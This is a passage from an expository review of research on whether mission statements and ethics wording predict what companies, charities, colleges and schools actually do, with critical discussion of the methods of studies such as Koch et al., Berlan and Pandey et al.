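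Advertising a virtue may even be a sign that a company lacks it. Loughran, McDonald and Yun (2009), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, searched the annual reports that US companies filed between 1994 and 2006 for terms related to ethics. Companies that used the terms were more likely to be in "sin" industries such as tobacco and gambling, to face class-action lawsuits, and to score badly on corporate governance. Loughran and colleagues concluded that managers who portray their companies as ethical are more likely to be misleading the public.

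This association could arise without deceit. A company under investigation has to reassure its investors, and may do so by describing its ethics code. In that case the trouble leads to the wording, much as struggling Canadian firms may have added financial goals to their mission statements. A tobacco company also always has more reason to discuss ethics than a maker of cardboard boxes. Whichever explanation is right, an observer who took the word "ethical" as a favorable sign would have made worse forecasts than one who ignored it.

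### Whether aspirational talk changes conduct later

*CSR as Aspirational Talk* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2013), an article on corporate social responsibility, argues that gaps between words and conduct can help organizations improve, whereas the studies above all treat them as failures. Leaders who publicly describe a company as better than it is raise the expectations of employees, customers and critics. An employee who wants safer equipment can then quote the chief executive's own words in a budget meeting, and the chief executive will find it embarrassing to refuse. Leaders may also come to believe in the ideals they profess. If critics punished every mismatch, the argument goes, companies would promise only what they already did, and this pressure would disappear.

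Under this argument, wording can influence conduct in a way that the shield account leaves out. The argument is hard to refute because it includes no date by which conduct should have caught up with the wording. Its first step is observable, however, because it requires that people cite the text and that citing it makes refusal more difficult.

Bebchuk and Tallarita found 42 shareholder proposals at 26 signatory companies that invoked the Business Roundtable's statement. Some asked the board to review whether the company's governance was consistent with it. Others asked Amazon and FedEx to put ordinary employees on their boards, Marriott to link executives' pay to the treatment of stakeholders, and Bank of America to become a public benefit corporation.

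Every company resisted the proposals. In about half the cases, the company asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, to let it leave the proposal off the ballot. Whenever a proposal reached a vote, the board recommended voting against it. Seventeen of the 26 companies said they already followed the Statement's principles and planned no major changes. JPMorgan Chase, whose chief executive chaired the Roundtable in 2019, told the SEC that the Statement "does not subject the Company to any new commitments." Apple wrote that its chief executive's signature "did not represent a shift in strategy."

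Lawyers drafted these replies, and SEC rules let a company exclude a proposal that it has already substantially implemented, so the companies had a reason to claim that nothing remained to be done, whatever their executives privately hoped. Still, none of them conceded even a small point. Together with the lack of improvement in violations through 2021, this counts against the idea that the Statement changed conduct within two years by giving people something to cite.

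The test is incomplete because it covers only proposals from shareholders, while Christensen and colleagues also have employees and managers in mind. A safety manager at a signatory may well have won an argument by quoting the Statement, and no public document would record it. Rajgopal, in an article from Columbia Business School, doubts that public commitments are worth much when nobody can hold companies to them, and sees pressure from customers as the best remaining option. The Statement can also be used against its apparent aim, as when the State Financial Officers Foundation (2024) cited it to attack the chief executives for turning away from shareholders.

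The signatories' defense also weakens the Statement as an example of aspirational talk. An aspiration can put pressure on a company only if people accept that its present conduct falls short. By insisting that they had met the standard for years, the companies presented the Statement as a description of their existing conduct, which required no further change. Their employees would have had much more to cite if the companies had published a target injury rate and admitted that they had not yet reached it.

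## Minneapolis–St. Paul charities: stated purposes compared with actual activities

It is easier to check whether charities follow their mission statements than whether large companies do, because charities usually name a service in theirs. An outsider can find out whether a charity runs a legal clinic, but there is no agreed test of whether a company pays "fairly." *The Effect of Networks on Organizational Missions* (Koch, Galaskiewicz and Pierson, 2014) compared what charities in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area wrote about their purposes with what their managers said the charities did in 1980, 1984, 1988 and 1992.

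The researchers sampled 326 of the area's 1,601 public charities, leaving out churches and most foundations, and the heads of 229 agreed to an interview. They went back three times over the next 15 years. By 1996, 156 of the organizations remained in the study, and 155 of those had usable mission statements.

In each round, managers chose from a list the services their organization provided before the researchers asked for its mission statement. The order matters because a manager who has just recited a mission may describe the work to fit it. Two of the three researchers then separately sorted each mission statement into fields such as health, housing and culture. They agreed 91% of the time, and the third settled the disagreements.

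### How closely stated and actual activities matched

Koch and colleagues estimated, for each of seven fields, how naming the field in the mission statement changed the odds that the organization treated it as a priority, controlling for the year and the organization's age, spending and sources of support. They used logit models, in which raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio. The coefficient for health and welfare was 3.57, which multiplies the odds by about 35. The coefficient for education was 1.97, which multiplies them by about 7.

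| Field | Coefficient | Odds ratio (approximate) | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recreation | 5.96 | 390 | .70 |
| Culture | 6.84 | 930 | .66 |
| Housing and urban development | 4.63 | 100 | .54 |
| Legal services | 2.78 | 16 | .47 |
| Health and welfare | 3.57 | 35 | .38 |
| Education | 1.97 | 7 | .15 |
| Science | 1.96 | 7 | .05 |

The pseudo-R² measures how much better a model fits the data than one with no predictors, from 0 for no improvement to 1 for a perfect fit. It reflects all the predictors in the model, including size and funding. In legal services, for example, larger and more publicly funded organizations were more likely to be active, so the mission statement accounts for only part of the .47.

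The averages and correlations that Koch and colleagues published for 1984 and 1988 imply approximate rates, which are easier to understand than odds ratios in the hundreds. About 80% of the organizations that named recreation in their mission statements gave it priority, compared with 2% of the others. For education, the rates were about 60% and 22%. In legal services, only about a quarter of the organizations that named the field gave it priority, but the odds ratio is still large because almost none of the others did.

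The science result rests on very few cases. In 1984 and 1988 combined, about seven mission statements named science and managers gave it priority about six times, apparently never at a charity whose statement named it. Any agreement between mission statements and managers' priorities must have come from the other two rounds.

The unevenness probably has to do with how clearly each field is defined. A theater or a softball league is easy to classify. Education is a looser category, since a clinic that holds classes for new parents can fairly claim to educate, and so can a museum with guided tours. Managers called education a priority in 30% of the interviews, while only 21% of the mission statements named it.

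### Why the test was an easy one

Koch and colleagues concluded that charities' mission statements accurately reflect the services they provide "and thus appear to be directing decision-making and action." The claim of accuracy is well supported, at least for broad fields, but the claim that the statements direct action is not, because the study compared wording and activities from the same year. The models' 620 observations cover all 155 organizations in all four rounds, so they can't include a delay between the two. The data would fit equally well whether charities wrote down what they were already doing or planned their work around their mission statements.

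Both measures also came from the organization itself, and nobody inspected the accounts or counted clients. The interviews are still better evidence than the Canadian business surveys, in which executives rated how much the mission influenced their staff, because naming a charity's main services requires no such judgment. But a manager who knows the mission statement well may describe the work in its terms, even when asked about the work first.

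The fields were so broad that a charity could change its conduct greatly and still match its mission statement. For example, it could close its free clinic, open one for paying patients, and remain a health organization with a health mission. An observer could often have learned as much from the charity's name as from its mission statement. Koch and colleagues also recorded which of 13 client groups, such as elderly people or teenagers, each mission statement mentioned, but they compared only the stated services with what the charities did. In 1984, 64 of the 155 organizations named no client group.

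Survivorship bias may also have made the match between stated purposes and activities look closer than it was. Nearly a third of the organizations first interviewed had dropped out by the end of the study. If charities that depart from their stated purposes are more likely to close, those that remain will show a closer match than charities in general. Koch and colleagues raise this possibility but do not resolve it.

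### Mission statements that moved toward those of partners

Koch and colleagues did look ahead in one respect, by testing what predicted the wording of a mission statement four years later. In 1984 and 1988, managers reported three kinds of tie to other organizations in the study: exchanging information; sharing staff, clients or facilities; and personally knowing someone there. For each charity and field, the researchers then calculated the share of the charity's partners whose mission statements named that field, giving more weight to partners with more kinds of tie.

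The charity's own earlier wording was by far the best predictor. Partners' wording added to it, with a coefficient of 2.57 for fields of activity and 2.44 for client groups. Those figures correspond to odds ratios of about 13 and 11, but they compare a charity all of whose partners name the field with a charity none of whose partners do, which is an extreme contrast. For a charity of average age, size and funding, the coefficients imply roughly these chances that its mission statement will name a field in four years:

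| Current mission statement | No partner names the field | Half of its partners do |
|---|---|---|
| Does not name the field | 1% | 5% |
| Names the field | 69% | 89% |

So a charity's current mission statement was the main guide to its next one. Adding the partners to the models raised the pseudo-R² only from .63 to .65 for activities and from .49 to .50 for client groups. Neither government funding nor reliance on donations and volunteers made a significant difference in the combined models, which goes against the common view that charities reword their missions to suit funders.

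The influence of partners also varied by category. Koch and colleagues tested each category separately and found a significant influence for six of the nine client groups they could test, including elderly people and people with disabilities, and for three of eight fields (housing, recreation, and environment and animals). Some categories changed too little to test. For example, all six organizations that named people with chemical dependency kept naming them throughout.

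Charities may learn new purposes from the organizations they have ties with. But a charity that is already planning a housing program has good reason to get to know housing organizations before it rewrites its mission statement. In that case, the plan would produce both the new partners and the new wording. Koch and colleagues accept that ties and missions can each shape the other, and data from two four-year intervals can't separate these effects.

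A larger limitation is that these models predict only wording, so they don't show whether a charity that adopted its partners' language also began doing similar work. In Meyer and Rowan's account, organizations borrow respectable goals from one another without changing their daily practice. The study offers a little evidence against this cynical reading, because partners' actual activities also predicted later wording in several fields, including housing and recreation. A charity that merely copied phrases would have had less reason to track what its partners did.

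### Colleges that claimed a liberal arts mission

Delucchi (1997), in *"Liberal Arts" Colleges and the Myth of Uniqueness*, tested a narrower claim by comparing colleges' statements that they had a liberal arts mission with the degrees they awarded. Liberal arts colleges traditionally teach subjects such as history, literature and physics for their general value, rather than to train students for a particular occupation. Many colleges that claimed this mission awarded most of their degrees in professional fields. In a related analysis of data from 1993–94, business was the most popular major at 55% of the colleges that publicly presented themselves as liberal arts institutions.

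The Minneapolis method would have missed this because it would have recorded each of these colleges as having an educational mission and providing education.

How bad the mismatch looks depends on how "liberal arts" is defined. The economist David Breneman counted a college as a liberal arts college only if it awarded at least 40% of its degrees in liberal arts fields and met other conditions, such as small size. A college with 55% of its graduates in business and nursing could meet the 40% threshold while awarding mostly professional degrees. Some colleges also require every student to take a common core of humanities and science courses, and might reasonably call that a liberal arts education. Delucchi's finding is strong evidence that the phrase is a poor guide to what students major in, but weaker evidence that the colleges were misleading anyone.

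The colleges had a motive to keep the phrase "liberal arts" whatever they taught, because the most prestigious institutions use it. In the early 1990s, 28 of 30 top-ranked universities and colleges described themselves in liberal arts terms. Colleges also adjust their wording to the reader. Researchers compared the mission statements on 98 small colleges' own websites with the versions published by *U.S. News*, which ranks colleges for prospective students, and judged 52 pairs dissimilar in both theme and phrasing. Anyone who tests a college's mission statement against its conduct has to say which version they used.

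Later counts suggest that many liberal arts colleges changed their curriculum but kept the wording of their mission statements. Breneman identified 212 liberal arts colleges in 1990, and by 2012 only 130 still met the criteria, according to the University of Washington's *New Study Suggests Liberal Arts Colleges Are Disappearing* (2012). Few of the other 82 had closed or merged. Baker, Baldwin and Makker's recount found that 36 had broadened their programs dramatically and that others had added some professional courses. Times Higher Education's *Disappearing Liberal Arts Colleges* quotes them as saying that many such colleges "cling to that historical identity in their mission statements." These colleges had drifted from both their original purpose and their current mission statements, so the unchanged wording would have misled an observer who took it as a sign of unchanged conduct.

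### Scoring the match by computer

Sorting mission statements by hand is slow, and it forces researchers to choose categories in advance. A newer method turns the mission statement and a description of the organization's programs into lists of numbers, called vectors, and measures how nearly the two point in the same direction. The measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(A,B)=\frac{\sum_i A_i B_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i A_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i B_i^2}}$$

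In the simplest version, each number counts how often a word appears. Suppose a charity's mission is "teach adults to read" and its program description is "teach adults to swim." If we ignore "to," each text has three different words, and they share two of them. The top of the fraction is 2, the bottom is √3 × √3 = 3, and the similarity is 0.67. Two texts with the same words in the same proportions score 1, regardless of length, and two with no words in common score 0.

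Now suppose the program description is "evening literacy classes for grown-ups." The mission promises exactly this, but the two texts share no words, so the score is 0, lower than the score for the swimming lessons, which have nothing to do with the mission. Researchers reduce this problem by using a language model to produce the vectors, so that words with related meanings get similar numbers.

Comparing word counts can also miss small but important edits. If a mission statement has 20 different words, each used once, and the board inserts "not," the similarity between the old and new versions is still about 0.98. A researcher who used this score to look for substantive revisions would classify a reversal of meaning as a minor edit.

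Ma, Jing and Han (2018), in *Predicting Mission Alignment and Preventing Mission Drift*, studied whether a foundation's revenue sources predict how well its programs match its mission, as measured by cosine similarity. Most of the programs they analyzed had educational purposes. They scored alignment in four ways, using the sum of a foundation's program similarities, the average, and a weighted version of each. The choice of score can reverse a ranking. A foundation with ten programs that each score 0.3 has a sum of 3 and an average of 0.3, so it ranks above a foundation with one program that scores 0.9 when similarities are summed, but below it when they are averaged.

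Alignment was higher in foundations that received more from individual donors and service fees, and lower in those that relied on membership dues and gifts from organizations. Ma and colleagues describe these differences as effects of revenue on alignment, but they could equally reflect how foundations write. A foundation that raises money from the public has a reason to describe every program in the language of its mission, which would raise its score without any change in the programs. The method has the same weakness as the Minneapolis interviews, but to a greater degree, because the same organization writes both texts. A foundation could get a perfect score by pasting its mission statement into its program description.

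Researchers might also get a different answer with different software. In *Measuring Mission Deviation in California Non-Profit Hospitals*, a student project at Stanford, Agrawal, Bradford and Portocarrero measured the distance between hospitals' mission statements and their annual community reports, then tried to explain it with six financial measures, such as the share of expenses that went to administration. The six measures explained 33% of the variation in distance with one language model and 1% with another. None of the six was individually significant even with the first model, though with 109 observations the project could have missed real relationships. Still, if the choice of language model matters that much, a score from any one model needs checking against an independent record of what the organization did.

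Xu, Zhao and Yang (2026), in *The Swaying Power of Business*, avoided much of this difficulty by applying the cosine formula to spending. They studied 214 charitable foundations set up by listed Chinese companies, using 16,765 grant projects from the foundations' annual reports. For each year, they calculated the share of a foundation's spending that went to each of 15 social causes, and they defined change as 1 minus the cosine similarity between one year's shares and the next year's. A foundation that moved from 80% education and 20% health to an even split would score 0.14. One that moved all its spending from those two causes to environmental work would score 1.

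Xu and colleagues found that foundations tended to change their giving when the parent company changed its lines of business. A company that moves into pharmaceuticals, for instance, may want its foundation to pay for health projects. This link was weaker where the foundation's executives had worked in nonprofits or where more of its money came from donors other than companies. Under those conditions, causes named in the mission statement were better protected from the parent company's changes than unnamed causes, so the wording does seem to help identify which grants are more likely to survive. However, this finding is an association, and a foundation may simply have named the causes its managers already cared about most.

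Xu and colleagues excluded 78 of the 214 foundations from this part of the analysis because their mission statements were too general to match with any cause. One typical phrase was "promote harmony of society," which is compatible with a grant to almost anyone.

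## Bay Area charities, arts groups and Michigan schools: mission wording and later spending or results

The Minneapolis study compared charities' mission statements with their activities in the same year, so it did not test whether the statements predict later activities. Predictions are most useful when something happens in the meantime to force a hard choice. The recession that began in late 2007 was such an event for American charities, many of which lost income while more people came to them for help.

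### Spending by Bay Area charities during the recession

Woody Powell, a sociologist at Stanford, and graduate students Christof Brandtner and Aaron Horvath studied how 196 charities in the San Francisco Bay Area fared through the recession, using data from 2005 to 2015. The sample came from an earlier Stanford project, whose researchers had interviewed more than 200 executive directors across ten counties. According to the Stanford Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society, the organizations ranged from soup kitchens and soccer clubs to private universities and major art museums. For the later study, the team also collected tax records, webpages, mission statements and new interviews.

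The team looked for predictors of insolvency and of changes in spending, which they treated as a sign of a charity's ability to serve its constituents. Charities that did strategic planning were less likely to become insolvent, and those oriented toward the needy spent more. Spending is something an organization does, so the second result bears more directly on whether mission statements predict conduct than any result in the studies of profit.

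How far this finding supports forecasts from wording depends on how the researchers identified a charity's orientation. A director's hour-long description of the charity's poorest clients gives much richer evidence than the phrase "low-income families" in a mission statement, but people reading the website would see only the statement. The project collected both kinds of material, and an orientation is broader than the wording used to express it. The safest reading is that a charity's purpose helped predict its spending, which is only indirect evidence that the published sentence would have done so.

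Revenue also mattered a great deal. Adding its yearly change to the team's models increased the share of the variation in spending that they explained by 10 percentage points for 2007–08, 25 for 2008–09 and 9 for 2009–10. When the team modeled the average change in spending over the whole period, the results were in the same direction, but the models explained little of the variation. The orientation toward the needy was one of several predictors in those models, so it can't have explained much by itself. It does have an advantage as a predictor, because an observer in 2007 could have known whom a charity served but not its 2009 income.

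The wording may also have had nothing to do with the extra spending. Exley, Lehr and Terry point out in *Nonprofits in Good Times and Bad Times* that hunger, poverty and homelessness rise in bad times. In 2009 a food bank would have had longer lines, while an orchestra might have had more empty seats. The food bank would probably have spent more even if its mission were only to "strengthen communities." The estimates were similar after adjusting for each charity's field, so this explanation is less likely to account for the whole result. But a single field can include both a free clinic and a foundation that pays for laboratory research. A sharper test would compare food banks that name the poor in their mission statements with food banks that don't.

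The team's results on insolvency also suggest that the type of work matters. Charities that provided services to clients became insolvent at less than a tenth of the rate of those that did not. Charities that relied on fees were slightly more likely to become insolvent. One performing arts group turned to fees when its government funding fell, and the researchers reported significant drift, apparently from its earlier purpose. A reader could have predicted that drift better from the group's accounts than from its old mission statement.

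Higher spending doesn't always mean more help, since a charity's rent can go up while it serves the same number of people. A charity that spends more as its income falls also uses up its reserves. In a separate analysis, the researchers found that insolvency in one year made closure 6.8 times as likely in the next, so a charity that serves the needy generously in a recession may be putting its later work at risk. But only eight charities in the sample had closed by the end of 2010, so survivorship bias should distort these results less than those from Minneapolis, where nearly a third of the organizations dropped out.

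The finding on strategic planning fits the earlier evidence that documents predict more when managers use them. *Decoupling Revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) draws on interviews with directors from a random sample of 200 nonprofits, some of which had adopted strategic plans only symbolically. In the recession study, though, 92% of organizations revised their plans at least every two years, which suggests that most managers took them seriously. Mission statements rarely get that much attention. But strategic plans are harder for outsiders to use, because charities are much less likely to publish them than their mission statements.

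### School mission statements and student achievement

Schools suit this kind of research because education authorities regularly test students and publish the results. *The Value of Mission Statements in Public Agencies* (Weiss and Piderit, 1999) found that some features of the wording of Michigan public schools' mission statements were associated with the schools' later performance. Michigan law had required school improvement plans to include a mission statement since 1990, so the researchers could compare wording without worrying that only the better-run schools had written one.

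Using later performance also removes one problem with the Canadian business surveys, because a school's test scores in 1995 can't have caused what it wrote in 1992. Its earlier scores could still have influenced the wording, since a school with good results in 1991 may write a confident mission statement and go on getting good results for the same reasons as before. Researchers can reduce this problem by studying changes in scores instead of their level, but a common cause can still produce the association. For example, a new principal might rewrite the mission statement in the fall and replace the reading program in the spring. If scores then rise, the reading program may account for the entire increase.

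*The Relationship Between School Mission Statements and School Performance Outcomes* (2021), a later dissertation on high schools, tested whether schools perform better on the themes their mission statements mention. The researcher found 13 themes. The most common included academic achievement, personal development, school climate and preparation for life after high school, while physical development and recognition were much rarer. He tested three themes: academic achievement, readiness for college and careers, and school climate. For each, he compared the average performance of schools that mentioned the theme with that of schools that did not, then tested whether schools that mentioned it more often did better on it. None of the tests showed a significant relationship.

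This is compatible with the Michigan study. Weiss and Piderit looked for features of wording that preceded better or worse performance, while the dissertation tested whether naming a goal goes with achieving it. A null result is unsurprising for a goal like academic achievement. Every high school is supposed to pursue it, so a school that leaves it out of its mission statement has not given it up. Test scores also depend heavily on the families a school serves, so differences between neighborhoods could easily hide a small effect of the school's priorities.

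The null results also don't show that schools ignored their mission statements. A school that promises to prepare students for college might hire two counselors and still send no more students to college because college tuition rose. To find out whether the school acted on its promise, a researcher would have to measure what it did, such as how many counselors it hired.

*Does a School's Mission Matter?*, a 2018 University of Notre Dame dissertation on Indiana schools, reports a more positive result. It used software to sort the language of mission statements into topics, then related four academic topics to students' achievement over time. It compared students who had used a state voucher to move to a private school with similar students who stayed in public schools. Voucher students did better at schools whose mission statements focused heavily on "academic success" or "every child." The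 dissertation reports no such relationship for the other two topics: achievement and standards, and the belief that children can learn.

It is hard to see why "academic success" should help students when "achievement and standards" does not. Chance may have produced some of the pattern. The wording may also have identified a certain type of private school, perhaps one that had a demanding curriculum or attracted ambitious parents. Matching students on their recorded characteristics would not fully remove differences in how much their parents cared about school. In that case, a parent choosing a school could still find the wording useful, as long as it reliably identified the better schools.

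A mission statement can guide teachers only if they know it. The dissertation also includes interviews and focus groups at 17 schools in one community. Staff at more than half of the schools knew the statement and found it relevant, but teachers and leaders at only about a third described moments when it had resonated with them. So the wording could have influenced teaching at some schools, but probably not at most.

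The dissertation also compared Indiana schools' mission statements from before the voucher program began with those from seven years later. Public and private schools emphasized distinctly different topics, but neither group's topics changed much, even though the vouchers gave schools a new reason to compete for students. This is discouraging for forecasting conduct from revisions, because schools can leave their mission statements almost unchanged even when their circumstances change greatly.

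The University of Melbourne's *School vision and mission statements should not be dismissed as empty words* reports that schools whose statements mentioned both academic goals and mental health tended to have higher achievement. About two-thirds of schools mentioned mental health. The researchers explicitly do not claim that these themes caused the higher achievement. Funding could explain the correlation, since a well-funded school can afford both a counselor and good teaching, and may well mention both.

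FE Week's *mission statements are the holy writ no one reads* reports a more general explanation from Coker, a critic of mission statements. Coker accepts that staff and students at successful schools often share a sense of purpose, but argues that the mission statement only reflects it. If that is right, a struggling school can't improve by copying a successful school's mission statement. Copying would also make the wording less useful to outsiders. Suppose that at first only schools that give extra help to weak students use the phrase "every child" in their mission statements. Parents can then use the phrase to find those schools. Once other schools notice that parents like the phrase and copy it, it no longer helps parents tell the schools apart.

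### Active language in the performing arts

Pandey, Kim and Pandey (2017), in *Do Mission Statements Matter for Nonprofit Performance?*, examined the tone of mission statements at US performing arts organizations, whereas most researchers who study the content of mission statements check which components they include, such as customers, products or values. They scored each statement with Diction, a program developed by the communication scholar Roderick Hart, which counts words from a set of dictionaries and combines the counts into broader measures. Pandey and colleagues used two of those measures.

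"Activity" measures language about movement, change and getting things done. "Commonality" measures language about the values a group shares. In each case, Diction puts the counts on a common scale, adds those for some kinds of language and subtracts those for others:

| Measure | Language that raises the score | Language that lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Aggression, accomplishment, communication, motion | Thinking, passivity, heavy use of adjectives |
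| Commonality | Shared norms, cooperation, rapport | Difference from the norm, exclusion, liberation |

A theater that "commissions, produces and tours new plays" would tend to score higher on activity than one that "believes in the timeless beauty of live drama." The scores can be sensitive to small choices, since one word makes up 4% of a 25-word mission statement.

Pandey and colleagues related the scores to two kinds of performance, instrumental and expressive. A nonprofit's instrumental function is to deliver services, which for a theater means putting on plays. Its expressive function is to give people a way to act on their values, for example by making art, volunteering or donating. Organizations with more active language performed better on both, but commonality had no clear relationship with either.

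The result for activity fits the idea that energetic language motivates staff and donors. It also fits the simpler explanation that busy organizations have more to describe. A dance company with 80 performances, a touring program and a school will naturally fill its mission statement with verbs, while a company that performs twice a year has less to list. Larger organizations are also more likely to employ professional fundraisers, who tend to write in an active style and also bring in donations by other means. An outsider could take active language as evidence that a company is busy, but its performance calendar would be much better evidence.

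Pandey and colleagues found no results for commonality and concluded that researchers need text tools designed for nonprofits. That seems right, because Hart developed Diction mainly to study political language. Diction counts words such as "unique" and "diverse" against commonality, though an arts group may use them to describe its shows or to welcome more of its community. But the activity scores came from the same program, so if it suits nonprofits badly, those scores are open to doubt too. Researchers are more inclined to question a measure when it fails to produce a result than when it produces the one they expected.

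### A survey in which managers rated their own organizations

Despite its limits, the arts study had the clear advantage that a computer scored the wording, so a director's pride in the organization could not raise the score. Patel, Booker and colleagues (2015), in *Mission statements and performance in non-profit organisations*, instead used an online survey in which respondents rated their own organizations' performance. They received 117 usable responses from 30 countries and found a significant positive relationship between mission statements and performance. The strength of the relationship depended on commitment to the organization, particularly emotional commitment. They concluded that nonprofits can improve their performance by communicating their mission and building emotional commitment to their cause.

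The survey doesn't support that advice. As in the Canadian business surveys, one person's general feelings about the organization could raise or lower all of their ratings together. It would not take much of this bias to produce a significant result. With 117 respondents, a simple correlation of about 0.18 passes the usual 5% test. If a quarter of the variation in each rating came from general feelings about the workplace, and nothing else connected the ratings, the correlation would be 0.25. The survey would then probably show a significant relationship between mission statements and performance where none existed.

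The finding on commitment agrees with the 2001 study of large Canadian and US organizations, in which missions had more influence where commitment was stronger. This agreement adds little because both studies relied on people's judgments of their own organizations, and Bart worked on both. Participation in the later survey was also voluntary, so people who care about mission statements may be overrepresented. The survey averaged fewer than four respondents per country, too few to separate the effect of a mission statement from differences in national conditions, such as how much governments pay for charities' work.

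## What happens when charities revise their missions

Most research on mission statements treats the wording as fixed. The exceptions, such as the studies of Minneapolis–St. Paul charities and Indiana schools, found that it usually changed little. When it does change, an observer has to decide whether the edit means anything. *Taking Nonprofits at Their Word* (Berlan, 2013) studied such edits by comparing the tax returns of 152 internationally active US charities year by year.

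Researchers on an earlier Syracuse University project drew the charities from 334 established organizations in fields such as humanitarian relief, human rights and the environment. Each had filed at least four annual returns and had more than $500,000 in public support, so the sample leaves out new and very small charities. The analysis uses 1,967 of their Form 990 returns, covering 1997 to 2010.

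Berlan and a colleague compared each charity's description of its purpose with the one on its previous return. They recorded a wording change when the charity added, removed or replaced key language about its values, purposes, targets or activities. They counted the change as substantive only if it altered the range of activities the stated purpose would allow.

The researchers found 266 wording changes, of which only 131 were substantive. Across about 1,800 pairs of successive returns, charities reworded their purpose about 15% of the time and revised it substantively about 7% of the time. The other edits changed key language but not what the charity could do under it. For example, a literacy charity that replaces "teach adults to read" with "help adults become confident readers" can go on running the same classes.

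Because the stricter count concerns activities, it could miss an edit that swapped one group of beneficiaries for another. It also depends on the coders' judgment about what a sentence permits, and a sentence can permit new work that the charity never starts. The people who set a charity's direction don't always write the text on its tax return. Berlan points out that whoever completes the form may paste in last year's description after the work has changed, or may rephrase it when the work is still the same.

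### The redesigned tax form

The strongest predictor of rewording was the year 2008. In Berlan's main model, the odds that a charity reworded its purpose that year were about 4.5 times those in 1998, the base year (coefficient 1.502). They were also nearly eight times those in 2007 and nearly five times those in 2009.

In 2008 the IRS introduced a redesigned Form 990 that asked charities to describe their purpose on the first page. The old form had asked for this on the third page, after most of the basic financial data. The IRS moved it because people who commented on the draft wanted each organization to be able to "tell its story" up front. The new placement gave charities a reason to reconsider a statement that few readers had previously reached.

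Berlan attributes the 2008 jump in rewording to the form rather than the financial crisis, and that seems right. If the crisis had made charities rethink their missions, the rate of rewording should have stayed high in 2009 and 2010, when many were still short of money, but it fell back at once. The crisis should also have unsettled other parts of these organizations, yet leadership changes did not become significantly more common in 2008.

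He suggests that many of the 2008 edits recorded changes that charities had made years before. A staff member who saw the old description on the new front page would have noticed it was out of date and corrected it. Other charities may have kept one text for their legal purpose and another for their mission, and simply put the mission where the coders had previously found the legal purpose.

Counting only substantive revisions doesn't remove the problem, because the odds of one in 2008 were about five times those in the base year. An overdue correction can greatly change the meaning of a sentence, but it reflects decisions made years earlier, so an outsider would be wrong to read it as news about the charity's plans.

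### Funding and the largest program

Government funding mattered much less than the form did. In Berlan's data, as in the Minneapolis–St. Paul study, it had no significant association with rewording, or with substantive revisions.

Charities that relied more on their largest source of funds, or on earnings and investments, were slightly less likely to reword their mission statements. Both results are statistically significant only at the 10% level, and both disappear when each charity is compared only with itself in other years. The first result also contradicts the usual theory that a charity with one dominant funder should be easier to pressure. Charities with a formal membership had about a third lower odds of rewording than those without, perhaps because members would have had to approve the new text.

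Spending on the largest program is more relevant because it reflects what a charity does. For each additional 10 percentage points of its budget that a charity spent on its largest program, the odds of a substantive mission revision were about 7% lower, or about 16% lower when each charity was compared with itself over time. This spending had no significant link to wording changes in general.

One would expect this pattern if substantive revisions are related to a charity's work and other edits mostly are not. For example, a relief agency that adds a large education program will spend a smaller share of its budget on food aid and need a broader mission statement. Still, the model tested several dozen variables, and a few would appear significant by chance. The result also concerns spending in the year of the revision, so it doesn't show whether the revision or the change in spending came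 first.

### What changed at the same time

*The Influence of Organizational Characteristics, Environmental Factors and Changes on Nonprofit Missions* (Berlan, 2012), a preliminary paper, comes closer to addressing timing. Berlan analyzed the first 48 charities to be fully coded and tested whether rewording was associated with three other kinds of change in the same year or the year before. The table gives the ranges of odds ratios that are reasonably compatible with the data, calculated from his standard errors.

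| Other change at the charity | In the same year | In the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| Its largest program | 3.1 (1.5 to 6.2) | 1.0 (0.5 to 2.2) |
| Its chief executive or board chair | 1.9 (1.0 to 3.4) | 1.6 (0.9 to 3.0) |
| Its name or address | 4.2 (1.4 to 13) | 0.7 (0.2 to 3.1) |

Charities clearly tended to reword their missions in years when other things were also changing. Changes in the previous year did not predict rewording. If charities usually updated their wording a year after changing their work, the ratios in the right-hand column would be well above 1. However, the ranges are too wide to rule out a modest effect, and looking back only one year would also miss the long-overdue corrections that seem to have been common in 2008.

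The link between mission changes and program changes may partly reflect how charities fill out their returns. The coders identified program changes from the program listings on the same returns, and Berlan acknowledges that this method can pick up a new description of an old program. A charity that rewrites the whole form will then appear to have changed both its mission and its programs. In the full sample, the odds of both changing together rose nearly eightfold in 2008 and fell back the next year, which fits this explanation. It is less convincing for the links between mission changes and a new chief executive or a new address.

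The small sample is another reason for caution. In the preliminary paper, human rights groups were much less likely than others to reword their missions, and charities with formal boards were more likely to. Neither result held in the full sample of 152. The dissertation's main models of rewording leave out the other changes, so the three same-year ratios were not retested on the full sample.

Both works try to explain why charities reword their missions, but an observer who has just seen an edit wants to know what comes next. The dissertation's statistical chapter examines changes that happened in the same year, and Berlan leaves longer lags and the effect on later finances to future research. The chapter therefore does not test whether charities that reworded their missions went on to change their programs more often than those that did not. Berlan's fourteen years of returns contain both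 the wording and the program listings, so that comparison looks feasible.

### A charity whose wording followed its work

In one of Berlan's four case studies, the order varied within a single organization. The Marshall Legacy Institute, founded in 1997, helps countries recover from war and is best known for supplying dogs that detect landmines.

| Return for | Change in the stated purpose | What the charity was doing |
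|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Replaces sharing knowledge through telecommunications and health institutions with reducing the threat of landmines | Had tried telemedicine and a peace conference; now spent most of its program budget on its dog program |
| 2000 | Names landmines as its "primary focus" | Preparing to supply its first dogs, which went to Eritrea and Lebanon in 2001 |
| 2006 | Adds its history and paragraphs on the dogs and on a program for schoolchildren | Had run the schoolchildren's program since 2003 |
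| 2007 | Goes back to a short description | Continued its landmine work |
| 2008 | Adds a mission paragraph that also mentions landmine survivors | Had run small projects for survivors for years; expanded them from 2009 |

The charity found its new direction in 1998, when Eritrea's president asked a visiting delegation for mine detection dogs. By the time the mission wording changed on the 1999 return, the dog program already accounted for more than half of program spending. A reader of that return could have correctly forecast years of landmine work from either the new wording or the accounts.

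The later edits would have been less useful. The charity added its schoolchildren's program to the description three years after the program began and removed it a year later, though the program continued. The 2008 mention of survivors comes closest to advance notice, since the charity expanded its work with them the following year. However, that work was not new, and the edit appeared on the first return to use the redesigned form. Berlan judges that the edits after 2000 changed the amount of detail but not the charity's activities or values.

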